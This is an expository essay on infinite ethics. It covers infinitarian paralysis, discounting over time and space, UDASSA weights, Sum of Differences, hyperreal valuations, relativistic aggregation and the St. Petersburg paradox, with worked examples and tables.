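
### Infinitarian paralysis

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls the resulting problem infinitarian paralysis. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy people, each with at least some fixed amount of welfare, and infinitely many people who are miserable by at least the same amount. It then contains infinite good and infinite bad. Saving a thousand lives adds only a finite amount of good, which leaves the infinite amount unchanged. So if the best act is the one that produces the largest total, preventing a famine is no better than causing one.

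If infinitely many happy people each have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many miserable people each have −1, the net total is undefined rather than zero, because it depends on how we group them, even when every grouping includes everybody. Grouping two happy people with each miserable one gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinitely good, while grouping two miserable people with each happy one gives an infinitely bad total.

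The problem affects theories that average welfare as well as those that add it up, because the average doesn't change when one life out of infinitely many gets better. In a theory that combines promoting welfare with special duties, only the duties would still guide action. Doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't help much, because even a 1% chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Bostrom thinks any theory with this implication must be revised or rejected.

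One response is to compare worlds without using totals. Discounting is more direct, since suitable weights would make the total finite, and saving a life would then increase it.

### Why the universe may be infinite

In the standard Big Bang model, space can be flat, curve back on itself like the surface of a ball, or curve the other way ("open"). Space that curves back on itself is finite. Flat and open universes are infinite in the simplest versions of the model, and Bostrom reports that the data favour one of these. Such a universe has infinitely many planets. If each planet has at least some fixed chance of producing intelligent life, however small, then infinitely many almost certainly do.

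*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson 2022) gives two further reasons. Inflation, the influential theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, implies infinitely many near-copies of everything on Earth. In some versions of the standard model of cosmology, the universe lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations occasionally produce living things, so this would happen infinitely often.

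None of this is conclusive. A flat universe can be finite if it wraps around, like a video game in which a ship that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Astronomers also can't distinguish perfect flatness from a very slight curve. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith, 2022) quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who calls the size of the universe an open question. Gialamas's model of dark energy predicts that the universe will eventually collapse, but that wouldn't settle the question, because a flat universe could still be infinitely wide when it collapsed.

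Bostrom sets aside one popular source of infinity, the "many worlds" version of quantum physics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. We can plausibly weight what happens in each branch by its quantum probability, and those probabilities add up to 1. Places and times have no such weights, so a planner would have to choose them.

### Weights over time

If there is a limit to how much welfare a year can contain, the discounted total is finite whenever the weights add up to a finite number. If welfare is constant, the total is finite only when they do. The table shows how many years of present welfare a future with constant welfare is worth under four discounting schemes.

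| Weight after t years | First 1,000 years | First million years | First billion years | Forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, e^(−0.01t) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 240 | 921 | 1,612 | Infinite |
| Squared hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.01t)² | 91 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Floor of 1%, with the other 99% falling exponentially | 109 | 10,099 | 10 million | Infinite |

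Psychologists often use the hyperbolic curve to describe how people discount their own futures. With weights of 1/(1 + kt), the total over T years is ln(1 + kT)/k, which grows slowly but without limit. When k is 1%, the total rises by about 230 years of present welfare each time T increases tenfold.

Squaring the hyperbolic weights is enough to make the total finite. The squared and exponential schemes both value an endless future at 100 years of present welfare, but the time after the first thousand years contributes 9 of those years under the squared scheme and about 40 hours under the exponential one. A life 10,000 years from now has a weight of about 1/10,000 under the squared scheme and 4 × 10^-44 under the exponential one.

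The squared scheme's yearly discount rate starts at 2%, falls to 0.18% after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero. So a finite total doesn't require a constant rate, or even a rate that stays above some positive level. The total is finite if the rate in year t eventually stays above p/t, for some number p greater than 1. A constant rate of 1% is therefore much more than a finite total requires.

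If welfare stays constant and its weight never falls below some positive floor, the total over an endless future is infinite, however low the floor is. With a floor of 1%, each century adds at least as much as one year of present welfare, and there are infinitely many centuries. Mogensen's and Lloyd's schemes, which rest on special ties, both end in a floor, so the discounting with the best moral support leaves an endless future infinitely valuable. To make the total finite, a planner would have to let the weight of later lives fall below every positive floor, which Lloyd found very implausible.

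A constant extinction risk makes expected welfare finite if the rate is known, but may not if the rate is unknown. Suppose a planner's probabilities for the annual rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving t years is then exactly 1/(1 + 0.01t), which is the hyperbolic curve again. The planner is certain that humanity will die out, yet humanity's expected lifetime is infinite, because the planner gives enough probability to very low rates, under which humanity would probably last a very long time.

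All these results assume that yearly welfare is bounded, and it might keep growing. A civilisation that spreads through evenly filled space at a steady speed grows in proportion to t³. Its discounted total is the integral of t³e^(−δt) over all future time. Integrating by parts three times brings out factors of 3/δ, 2/δ and 1/δ, and the integral that remains is 1/δ, so the total is

3/δ × 2/δ × 1/δ × 1/δ = 6/δ⁴

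which is finite for any positive δ. It is also extremely sensitive to δ. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the value of a constant future by 10 and the value of this one by 10,000. The most valuable year after discounting is year 3/δ, which is year 300 at 1% and year 3,000 at 0.1%.

However, no constant discount rate gives a finite total for every kind of growth. If welfare grows exponentially at a rate g, the total is 1/(δ − g) times the present year's welfare as long as g is below δ. With δ at 1%, growth of 0.9% makes the total equal to 1,000 years of welfare at the present level, and growth of 1% makes it infinite.

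### Weights over space

If space is infinite and evenly populated, discounting for time alone does not give a finite total, because infinitely many people are alive this year and each gets a weight of 1 however high δ is. Bostrom concludes that discounting would have to cover space as well as time, which he thinks is too objectionable to accept. He cites Parfit's remark about caring less about people with each yard of distance to show how absurd spatial discounting seems.

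The weights also have to fall faster over space than over time, because there is more room farther out. A thin shell around the Earth at distance r has an area of 4πr², so if people are evenly spread, a shell of the same thickness ten times as far away holds a hundred times as many people. The total is proportional to the sum, over all shells, of r² times the weight at r. With weights of 1/r^p, this sum is finite only if p is greater than 3.

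An inverse-square rule, like the one light and gravity follow, gives an infinite total. Each shell's larger population exactly offsets its lower weight, so every shell adds the same amount. The table covers everyone beyond a distance of 1, in any unit of length, and is scaled so that a shell of thickness 1 at that distance contributes 1.

| Weight at distance r | Total out to 10 | Out to 1,000 | Out to a million | Forever |
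| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/r² | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | Infinite |
| 1/r³ | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | Infinite |
| 1/r⁴ | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

A constant discount rate also gives a finite total. At 1% per light-year, all of infinite space counts for as much as 25 million cubic light-years at full weight. If space is open rather than flat, the volume of successive shells eventually grows exponentially with distance, so weights that fall as a power of r are not enough. The discount rate must then be at least constant, and high enough to outpace that growth.

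These conditions restrict weights only at very great distances. A planner could give full weight to everyone within the affectable universe, out to 16.5 billion light-years, and let weights fall as 1/r⁴ from there. The total would be finite, and the people beyond that boundary would together count three times as much as the people inside it. By current physics, everyone whom people on Earth could ever help would get full weight.

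This is far milder than discounting for every yard of distance, but it isn't impartial. The weights have to be centred somewhere, presumably on the planner, so two equally well-informed planners in distant galaxies would value the same life differently. If the boundary turned out to be farther away than Ord calculates, the planner would also give less weight to some people within reach.

### When value outgrows the weights

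Bostrom objects more generally that, whatever the discount factor, value increases with distance faster than the weights shrink in some possible worlds. If the weight halves with each generation, a world in which welfare doubles with each generation has an infinite total again.

The same construction works against any scheme in which every weight is positive. If each location with weight w has welfare 1/w, it contributes 1 to the total, and infinitely many locations make the total infinite. Carlsmith adds that multiplying everyone's welfare in such a world by a million leaves the total infinite, so the scheme can't rank the better world higher, which is the problem weights were supposed to solve.

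The only way to guarantee a finite total is to set the weights to zero beyond some point, and even this wouldn't be enough if a single location could hold infinite value. Bostrom calls the region beyond that point an "ethics-free zone" and thinks it would make a travesty of the theory. Under the theory, torture there would be no worse than happiness.

Someone might reply that such worlds are impossible. Carlsmith, who credits a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considers a version of this reply that assigns weights to momentary experiences. A life can last any length of time, but perhaps a single moment can contain only a limited amount of pleasure.

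Physics gives this reply some support. Trying to store more and more information in a region of fixed size eventually takes so much energy that the region collapses into a black hole. A sphere a metre across can hold at most about 4 × 10^69 bits, so it has a finite number of distinguishable states. If welfare depends only on physical states, and each state has finite value, one of those states is the best that any such sphere could ever contain. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation's territory can't keep growing exponentially by conquest. The expansion of space adds volume but no matter. Given these limits, an exponential discount over time and a steep enough one over space would make the total finite.

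The reply is much weaker once a planner admits that physics could be wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that value can outgrow the weights without limit. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so the expected total is infinite whatever the other possibilities are like. Bostrom makes this point against a different proposal, which counts only the effects of our acts and relies on relativity to keep those finite. He thinks reasonable people must give some probability to relativity being wrong. That uncertainty is part of their actual situation, so a theory can't be defended on the grounds that it only has to work in realistic cases.

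Carlsmith finds the reply evasive for another reason. Philosophers discuss worlds with welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and have clear opinions about some of them. A theory that rules these worlds out doesn't rank them. This complaint seems less serious. A planner can reasonably care more about evaluating the actual universe correctly than about covering every imaginable one, but then needs another way to handle the remote chance that physics is wrong.

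Bostrom points out that capping the value of the whole world gives a finite total but doesn't end the paralysis. Such a cap could, for example, come from making each extra unit of happiness count for less the more happiness there already is. If the universe already contains infinite happiness, its value is at the cap, and saving a life can't raise it. Weights attached to locations avoid this problem because each person keeps a positive weight however many others there are.

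### Weighting places by how briefly they can be described

Such weights could also depend on how briefly a computer program can specify a moment of experience, rather than on distance. In the late 1990s the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Christiano seems to have arrived at the same idea independently in 2011. It began as a theory about what people should expect to observe, in which you treat your present moment of experience as if it were drawn at random from all such moments, with better odds for those with shorter specifications. Carlsmith discusses an ethical version, which uses the same odds as moral weights.

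In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney gives the weight as roughly

w(x) = 2^(−K(x))

where K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces x on some chosen general-purpose computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. Finney expects the most important programs to have two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer in it. Within a single universe, people's weights then differ only because some are easier to locate than others.

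The weights have a finite sum because they can't add up to more than the probabilities of all the programs that could be written by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). As long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, at most one can come up, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1.

The condition about beginnings is easy to overlook. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an endless row of rooms that have binary numbers on their doors, starting with 0. A room whose number has b digits gets a weight of 1/2^(b+1). The total is infinite, not 1 as he takes it to be. Each extra digit halves the weight but doubles the number of rooms, so every group of rooms in the table adds another quarter.

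Putting b − 1 zeros in front of a number with b binary digits fixes the mistake, because a computer can then count the zeros to find where the number ends. Room 5, or 101 in binary, becomes 00101. The description now takes 2b − 1 bits, and with the rooms numbered from 1, the weights add up to exactly 1.

| Rooms | Carlsmith's weight for each | Group total | Repaired weight for each | Group total |
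| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Weights like these fall very slowly. The millionth room has a weight of about 2 × 10^-12, whereas a discount of 1% per room would give it about 10^-4343. Finney notes that the universal distribution is dominant, which means that no computable weighting with a finite total can exceed it by more than a constant factor. If we must use unequal weights because the world is infinite, the universal distribution discounts nearly as gently as possible.

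The choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, is arbitrary. A language could use the single bit 0 to mean "room 1,000,000" and put a 1 in front of every other description. The person in that room then has a weight of at least 1/2, and everyone else's weight falls by half. The total is still finite, but a tiny benefit to that person now outweighs a large benefit to almost anyone else.

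In an entry also called *UDASSA*, King and Ravid give what amounts to a partial answer by bounding the disagreement between two such weightings. If a program of c bits can translate one language into another, switching languages can't lower anyone's weight by a factor of more than 2^c. This is reassuring for someone who will collect endless evidence, since a fixed factor eventually stops mattering. It is much less reassuring for someone who has to choose between two groups of people today, because a 100-bit translator allows a factor as large as 10^30, which is more than enough to reverse the choice.

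The weights would also be strange even if everyone agreed on a language. Room 2^1000 has a short description, because its number in binary is 1 followed by a thousand zeros. Most numbers of about that length have no pattern, so a program has to include all thousand or so digits. Someone in room 2^1000 would count for vastly more than people in almost all the rooms before it. Discounting for distance at least never gives a farther person more weight than a nearer one.

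Carlsmith objects that planners using these weights would pay a lot just to move people around. With the repaired weights, moving four happy people from rooms 100–103 to rooms 1–4 makes their happiness count 1,600 times as much, though none of them feels any different. This happens even if those four are the only people who exist, so the weights distort finite cases that needed no repair. One happy person in room 1 would also fully offset infinitely many people in the other rooms, each as miserable as that person is happy.

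An unsigned comment on *On infinite ethics* defends the weights with a coin-flipping example. You flip a coin until it comes up tails, and you can choose between suffering if that takes more than 100 flips and suffering if it takes fewer. The first option is clearly better, although it involves suffering in infinitely many possible outcomes and the second does in only 99. Counting outcomes is therefore a mistake, and the comment suggests that counting people may be a similar mistake.

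The comparison shows that infinitely many cases can reasonably have a small total weight. But only one of the coin's outcomes will happen, and the first option has just a 2^-100 chance of hurting anyone. The people in the rooms all exist and suffer. A short description of a room may make it easier to find, but that is no reason to think that pain there matters more.

Dai eventually gave up UDASSA in favour of a different theory of decision-making. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, calls it a flawed but useful stepping stone, and worries that an AI built on it could never accept that uncomputable things exist, whatever evidence it saw. UDASSA has a similar defect as a moral theory, because it would give zero weight to anyone whose experiences no program could specify, and so would ignore whatever happened to them.

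## Comparing infinite worlds without discounting

To choose between two options, a planner only needs to know which outcome is better, not the total value of each. Two worlds can each contain infinite value and still differ by an amount that is easy to measure. Several methods use this fact to compare infinite worlds without giving anyone's welfare less weight.

### Adding up the differences

The simplest method compares two worlds person by person. Both rows of welfare levels below go on forever, with a welfare of 1 for everyone from person 4 onwards.

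| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this rule Sum of Differences. If someone exists in only one of the worlds, the rule counts their welfare in the other as zero. Nearly every proposal for extending impartial aggregation to infinite worlds agrees with this rule.

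The rule can also handle infinitely many differences if their sum is the same in any order. If everyone gains at least 1, the sum is infinite in any order. But 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... adds up to about 0.69 in that order, and rearranging the terms can make the sum any number. People have no natural order, so the rule doesn't rank the worlds in such cases.

Goodman and Lederman proved that if each world contains only finitely many welfare levels, Sum of Differences makes every comparison that any rule meeting three conditions could make. The first condition is strong Pareto. The second is permutation invariance, which rules out using people's order. The third is that if one world is at least as good as another, this remains true after we average each of them, person by person, with the same third world. Methods that rank more pairs of worlds usually give up permutation invariance by using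 where or when people live.

### Risky options

Tarsney and Wilkinson also extend the rule to uncertain outcomes. For each person and each possible level of welfare, they multiply the level by the difference between its probabilities under the two options, then add up the results. In this example, a coin flip determines the outcome of either option.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Each later person |
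| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 1, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 2, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each later person has a 50% chance of a welfare of 1 under both options, so they add nothing to the sum. The first three people have an expected total welfare of 3 under option 1 and 2 under option 2, so option 1 is better.

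The result would be the same if option 2 gave the later people their welfare of 1 on tails instead of heads, because the rule depends only on each person's chances, which wouldn't change. Yet the choice would then make a difference to every later person, whichever way the coin fell.

Even this extended rule cannot rank the options in some easy cases. Suppose an endless population has a 10% chance of existing. Under the first option, each member has a 5.1% chance of a welfare of 2 and a 4.9% chance of a welfare of 1. Under the second, both chances are 5%. The first option is obviously better, but each person adds 0.002 to the sum and subtracts 0.001, and infinitely many of these positive and negative terms have no definite total. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring welfare from 1 instead of 0. Each person then adds 0.001 and subtracts nothing, so the rule ranks the first option higher.

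### Counting outwards through space and time

Suppose an immortal person has always existed and always will. In one world, her daily welfare alternates between 3 and 2. In the other, it alternates between 4 and 0. The daily differences are −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, so Sum of Differences can't rank the worlds. But the first world contains more welfare over any four or more consecutive days.

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan turned this observation into a rule in 1997. As Bostrom presents it, one world is better than another if we can expand any limited region of time or space until the first world contains more value there, and it still does however much further we expand the region.

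Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, applies a version of this rule to space and time together, using another of Vallentyne and Kagan's examples. One world has happy lives at evenly spaced places, but only at a single moment. The other has none at that moment but has the same number at every later one. We count the lives within a growing distance of a starting point. If space has one dimension and we start on one of the lives in the first world, the first world has 21 lives within a distance of 10 and the second has 148. Within 100, the counts are 201 and 15,608. The second world eventually has the higher count from any starting point, so by this rule it is better.

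### Letting the discount rate go to zero

Sometimes neither world stays ahead. With the streams (2, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, ...) and (0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, ...), the first stream's total is ahead by 2 after one generation and behind by 1 after two, and the difference keeps alternating between these values.

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, discount both streams and then let the discount rate fall to zero. If β is each generation's weight relative to the one before, the first stream's lead is

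2 − 3β + 3β² − 3β³ + ... = 2 − 3β/(1 + β)

This is 0.58 when β is 0.9 and 0.51 when β is 0.99, and it approaches 0.5 as β approaches 1, so the first stream is better by half a unit. Discounting is only a step in the calculation here, because any two generations have the same weight in the limit and swapping them never changes the result.

Jonsson and Voorneveld also derive this method from the principle that inserting a new first generation, and moving everyone else back by one, leaves a stream equally good if the new generation's welfare equals the stream's average. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), that average is 1/2. To see why, let c be the level that makes (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By stationarity, inserting a second c also leaves the stream equally good. But (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differs from the original only in the first two generations, which total 2c in one stream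 and 1 in the other, so c must be 1/2. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which inserts 0 instead of 1/2, is therefore worse than (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

The method still can't rank every pair. Suppose two streams take turns being ahead by one unit per generation, and each turn is a hundred times as long as the one before. The ranking then keeps reversing as the discount rate falls. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a later result by Jonsson that the method can rank any two streams from a standard model of repeated choice, if there are finitely many options at each step. Having finitely many options can't be enough by itself, since a planner who chose a welfare of 0 or 1 for each generation could produce the two streams above.

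### Giving infinite worlds numerical values

These methods mostly rank worlds without assigning them values. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns values using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An endless list of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal, and Ord uses the list of running totals of a world's value.

- The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3, ..., and Ord calls this infinite number ω (omega).
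- The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + ... are 2, 4, 6, ..., which is 2ω.
- The running totals of 0 + 1 + 1 + ... are 0, 1, 2, ..., which is ω − 1.

The second stream is therefore twice as good as the first, and the third is worse by exactly 1.

Assigning values to worlds helps when outcomes are uncertain. In one of Bostrom's examples, a planner chooses between (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) for certain, which is worth ω + 2, and a gamble. The gamble produces (1, 1, 1, ...), worth ω, with probability p, and otherwise (1, 4, 1, 1, ...), worth ω + 3. Its expected value is ω + 3 − 3p, so it is better than the certain outcome if p is below 1/3.

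Ord treats two lists as the same number when they match at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies, for every set of positions, whether it counts as large. A set must be large if it leaves out only finitely many positions or contains another large set. The positions that two large sets share must also form a large set. For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all other positions must be large, but not both. Many ultrafilters satisfy these rules, and proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice, so nobody can fully specify one.

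The choice of which sets count as large can reverse the verdict on a world. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd positions form a large set, the sum is (ω + 1)/2, which is infinitely good. If the even positions do, it is −ω/2, which is infinitely bad, and nothing about the world itself gives a reason to prefer either answer.

Ord accepts only the conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter. It is then indeterminate whether this sum is positive, but adding 7 to one term still raises it by exactly 7. He also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, though he doesn't yet know how to define the average. Weighting the two answers equally gives 1/4, which is also the limit of the discounted sum as the discount rate goes to zero.

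The table compares the methods on three pairs of streams. In the hyperreal comparison of the third pair, the first stream leads by 2 if the odd positions form the large set and trails by 1 if the even positions do.

| Streams | Sum of Differences | Expanding regions | Rate going to zero | Hyperreals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 0, 0, 1, ...) | First better | First better | First better | First better |
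| (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) and (4, 0, 4, 0, ...) | No verdict | First better | First better | First better |
| (2, 0, 3, 0, ...) and (0, 3, 0, 3, ...) | No verdict | No verdict | First better | Depends on the ultrafilter |

If we require every ultrafilter to agree, Ord's theory ranks one stream above another exactly when the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead. Choosing one ultrafilter would rank every pair of streams, but nobody could work out all the rankings. Zame and Lauwers showed that every complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity has this problem.

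Ord concludes that infinite futures are a poor reason to adopt pure time preference. Discounting also changes how we rank finite futures, and he thinks "it would be rash to change our fundamental values" about those because of a technical problem that other mathematics may solve. His theory supports this conclusion well for endless time, where a planner can add up welfare from the present onwards, every generation counts equally, and neither the present nor the future alone determines the ranking.

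Ord's theory is less successful for infinite space. He adds up the welfare inside a sphere or cube as it grows to cover all of space. If welfare is evenly spread, the total is proportional to ω³. But the sphere or cube needs a centre, and physicists generally think space has no special point. The choice of centre can determine whether the total is positive or negative. In one of Bostrom's examples, a line of places has welfare levels of ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Counting outwards from the place with −1 gives running totals of −1, −3, −5 and so on, while counting from the place with 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and so on.

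Worlds that are infinite in both space and time create another problem. If each moment has a value of ω, multiplying by the number of moments gives a total of ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, ...) also adds up to ω², although it is worse at every moment. Ord says his theory needs substantial further work before it can apply to a realistic universe.

### The cost of using positions

Every method that counts through space or time makes the arrangement of people matter. Suppose a hotel has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each, and two out of every three guests are happy. If the guests swapped rooms so that only one room in three had a happy guest, each guest would feel the same as before, but counting along the corridor would rank the new arrangement as worse. Bostrom points out that this conflicts with the utilitarian idea that a world can get worse only if someone in it becomes worse off.

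Hibernation can have a similar effect. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with finite energy could live forever by sleeping for longer and longer periods between spells of activity. If it is active only in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has 30 active years in the first billion. Ord values such a future at roughly the logarithm of ω, which is tiny compared with ω. But the sleepers wouldn't notice the gaps and would still have infinitely many years of conscious life, so it is hard to see why the gaps should make those years so much less valuable.

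One could avoid these conclusions by treating people, rather than places or times, as the locations. The two approaches can give completely different results. In the table, both rows continue forever in both directions, and P1, P2 and so on are people.

| Place | ... | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | ... | P1 has 1 | P2 has 2 | P3 has 3 | P4 has 4 | P5 has 5 | ... |
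| World B | ... | P−1 has 0 | P0 has 1 | P1 has 2 | P2 has 3 | P3 has 4 | ... |

Every place has one unit less welfare in B than in A, but every person has one unit more. Sum of Differences therefore favours A if the locations are places and B if they are people. *Infinite Utilitarianism* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2004) defends weak Pareto for infinite worlds, but the principle can't hold for both people and places, so a planner must choose which to apply it to.

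Although places don't feel anything, Wilkinson favours comparing infinite worlds by places and times rather than by people, because comparing by people leaves too many real choices without a verdict. A small act today can change who is born later. If the future is endless, two options could therefore lead to entirely different infinite populations, each with infinitely many good and bad lives. Comparing them person by person would then give no definite sum, whereas comparing them region by region might still show that one population is doing better.

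Uncertainty creates a further conflict, even if people are the only locations. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) examine the principles that an option is better if it is better for everyone, and that it is better if it is certain to turn out better. Suppose an endless population is divided into groups of 10, 30, 90 and so on, and a coin is flipped until it lands tails. If that takes n flips, everyone in group n gains 1 and everyone in group n + 1 loses 0.4. Each person's expected gain is positive, but the total is certain to fall, so the two principles can conflict.

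1. The chance of exactly n flips is 1/2^n. Someone in group 2 therefore has a 1/4 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/2 chance of losing 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.05. People in every other group also expect to gain.
2. If the first flip lands tails, 10 people gain 1 and 30 people lose 0.4, for a net loss of 2. Each later group is also three times the size of the one before, so there is a net loss whatever the number of flips.

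Everyone should want the coin flipped for their own sake, yet the result is certain to be worse overall. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule doesn't rank flipping against not flipping, because its sum has no definite value here. Hong and Russell show that the conflict also affects many theories other than utilitarianism and many ways of handling risk other than expected value.

### Why relativity makes this harder

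Counting outwards through space and time requires a measure of distance, and observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and times. In Wilkinson's example, a civilisation on the planet Erid will last forever, with happy people born at regular intervals. A visiting spaceship would set the planet moving slightly but would not otherwise change anyone's life.

To make the effect easier to see, suppose the visit sets Erid moving at 80% of the speed of light. For an observer who stays behind, the moving planet has only 60 births in the time that an undisturbed one has 100, so counting outwards makes the visit look bad. For the people on the moving planet, the undisturbed planet has only 60 births for every 100 of theirs, so the visit looks good. The same disagreement arises at any speed above zero.

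A planner could let the ranking depend on the observer's speed, but then someone could make a world better just by speeding up. The planner could instead accept only rankings that all observers share, but that leaves the worlds unranked even in this simple case.

Wilkinson instead uses a measure of separation that all observers agree on, based on the square of the distance in space minus the square of the distance in time, in units that make the speed of light 1. This creates a new problem, because the set of points within a given separation is infinitely large and can contain infinite value.

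Wilkinson's solution is to start counting from a point in the decision-maker's past. Only a finite part of each region then overlaps with the decision-maker's future, which is the only place where the options can differ. One world is better if at least one starting point puts it permanently ahead by a finite amount and no starting point puts it permanently behind. Under this rule, the moving and undisturbed planets are equally good. Wilkinson expects a similar rule to work when gravity curves space and time, though he has checked this in detail only for simple cases.

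### Ignoring what we can't predictably affect

Most choices may not require a method for comparing infinite worlds. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that a planner can usually ignore the infinite part of the universe.

1. If two options give a location the same chances of each level of welfare, that location adds nothing to the comparison.
2. Nothing we do can travel faster than light, and life as we know it will end when the universe runs out of usable energy. Our acts can therefore affect only finitely many lives before then.
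3. After that, random fluctuations might occasionally produce conscious minds, forever. Our acts might change which minds appear, but we have no evidence about how, so they don't change the chances.
4. The options therefore differ predictably at only finitely many locations, and we can compare them by adding up expected value there.

This argument works well for acts like building a sea wall. It is weaker for acts that affect whether humanity survives, because our descendants might find ways to create infinitely many lives. Some physicists have speculated that new universes could form from existing ones, or that a computer could complete infinitely many calculations in a finite time. If there is any chance that our descendants could use either possibility, preventing extinction changes the prospects of infinitely many people.

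Some of these cases are still easy. If everyone in an endless population would have a good life, raising the chance that they exist from 50% to 51% is an infinite improvement. But if the population would contain infinitely many good and infinitely many bad lives, Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule gives no ranking. It also doesn't determine whether we should try to shape our descendants' values so that welfare levels alternate between 2 and 6 rather than between 3 and 4. Counting by place would favour the first option, which has an average of 4 instead of 3.5, but the ranking would then depend on how people are arranged.

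Another exception arises if, as some philosophers think, we should treat a choice as evidence of what similar people elsewhere will do. If the universe contains infinitely many near-copies of a donor, her decision to give is evidence about what people do in infinitely many places she could never reach.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects will probably strengthen the case for prioritising the far future if we can compare them. If we often can't, many people will take that as a reason to reject impartial aggregation altogether. They still think that discounting and the other alternatives have worse drawbacks, but admit that nobody has yet found the right theory.

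### Counting only the effects of our acts

A planner could also evaluate only the changes they cause, which Bostrom calls the causal approach. Suppose an endless line of people alternates between welfare levels of 1 and −1, and you can raise one person's welfare by 1. The world's total welfare is undefined whether or not you do, but the change you cause is worth 1, so on this approach you should make it.

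Bostrom objects that this approach tells people to do good even when doing so doesn't make the world better. He also thinks it fails to prevent paralysis, because there is a remote chance that relativity is wrong and our acts have infinite effects. Ignoring effects that would require faster-than-light influence would be wrong if we came to think such influence was likely. It also wouldn't be enough to prevent paralysis, because in some models of the universe we could affect infinitely many people without exceeding the speed of light.

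Sum of Differences avoids the first objection, because it counts helping one person in the line as making the world better by exactly 1. The second objection is also less serious for Tarsney and Wilkinson's version. A small chance of infinite effects doesn't automatically make every option incomparable, since effects that are equally likely under both options cancel out, and a change that helps infinitely many people and harms no one still counts as an improvement. Paralysis is a threat only when an act predictably helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others.

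## Huge stakes at tiny probabilities

A planner who is certain that the universe is finite can still face an option with infinite expected value. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, 2^n happy people will exist. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible number of flips adds one life to the expected population:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

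The sum is infinite, even though every possible population is finite and there is a 50% chance of only two people. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published the puzzle in 1738 in the proceedings of the St Petersburg academy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the usual version, the prizes are money.

The expected population is infinite only because the prizes have no upper limit. If at most 10^45 people could ever live, as in Newberry's largest scenario, the prizes would stop growing after 150 flips and the gamble would be worth only about 150 lives. But even a small chance that there is no such limit makes the expected population infinite again.

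### A gamble better than all its prizes

If the flipping stopped after n flips, with no prize unless the coin had landed heads by then, the gamble would be worth n lives. The full gamble is better than this version for every n. Someone who adds up lives must therefore prefer it to any finite number of lives, including every prize it could produce. Ord's hyperreal numbers can give the gamble an exact infinite value, but a world certain to be worth that much would be better than any outcome of the gamble.

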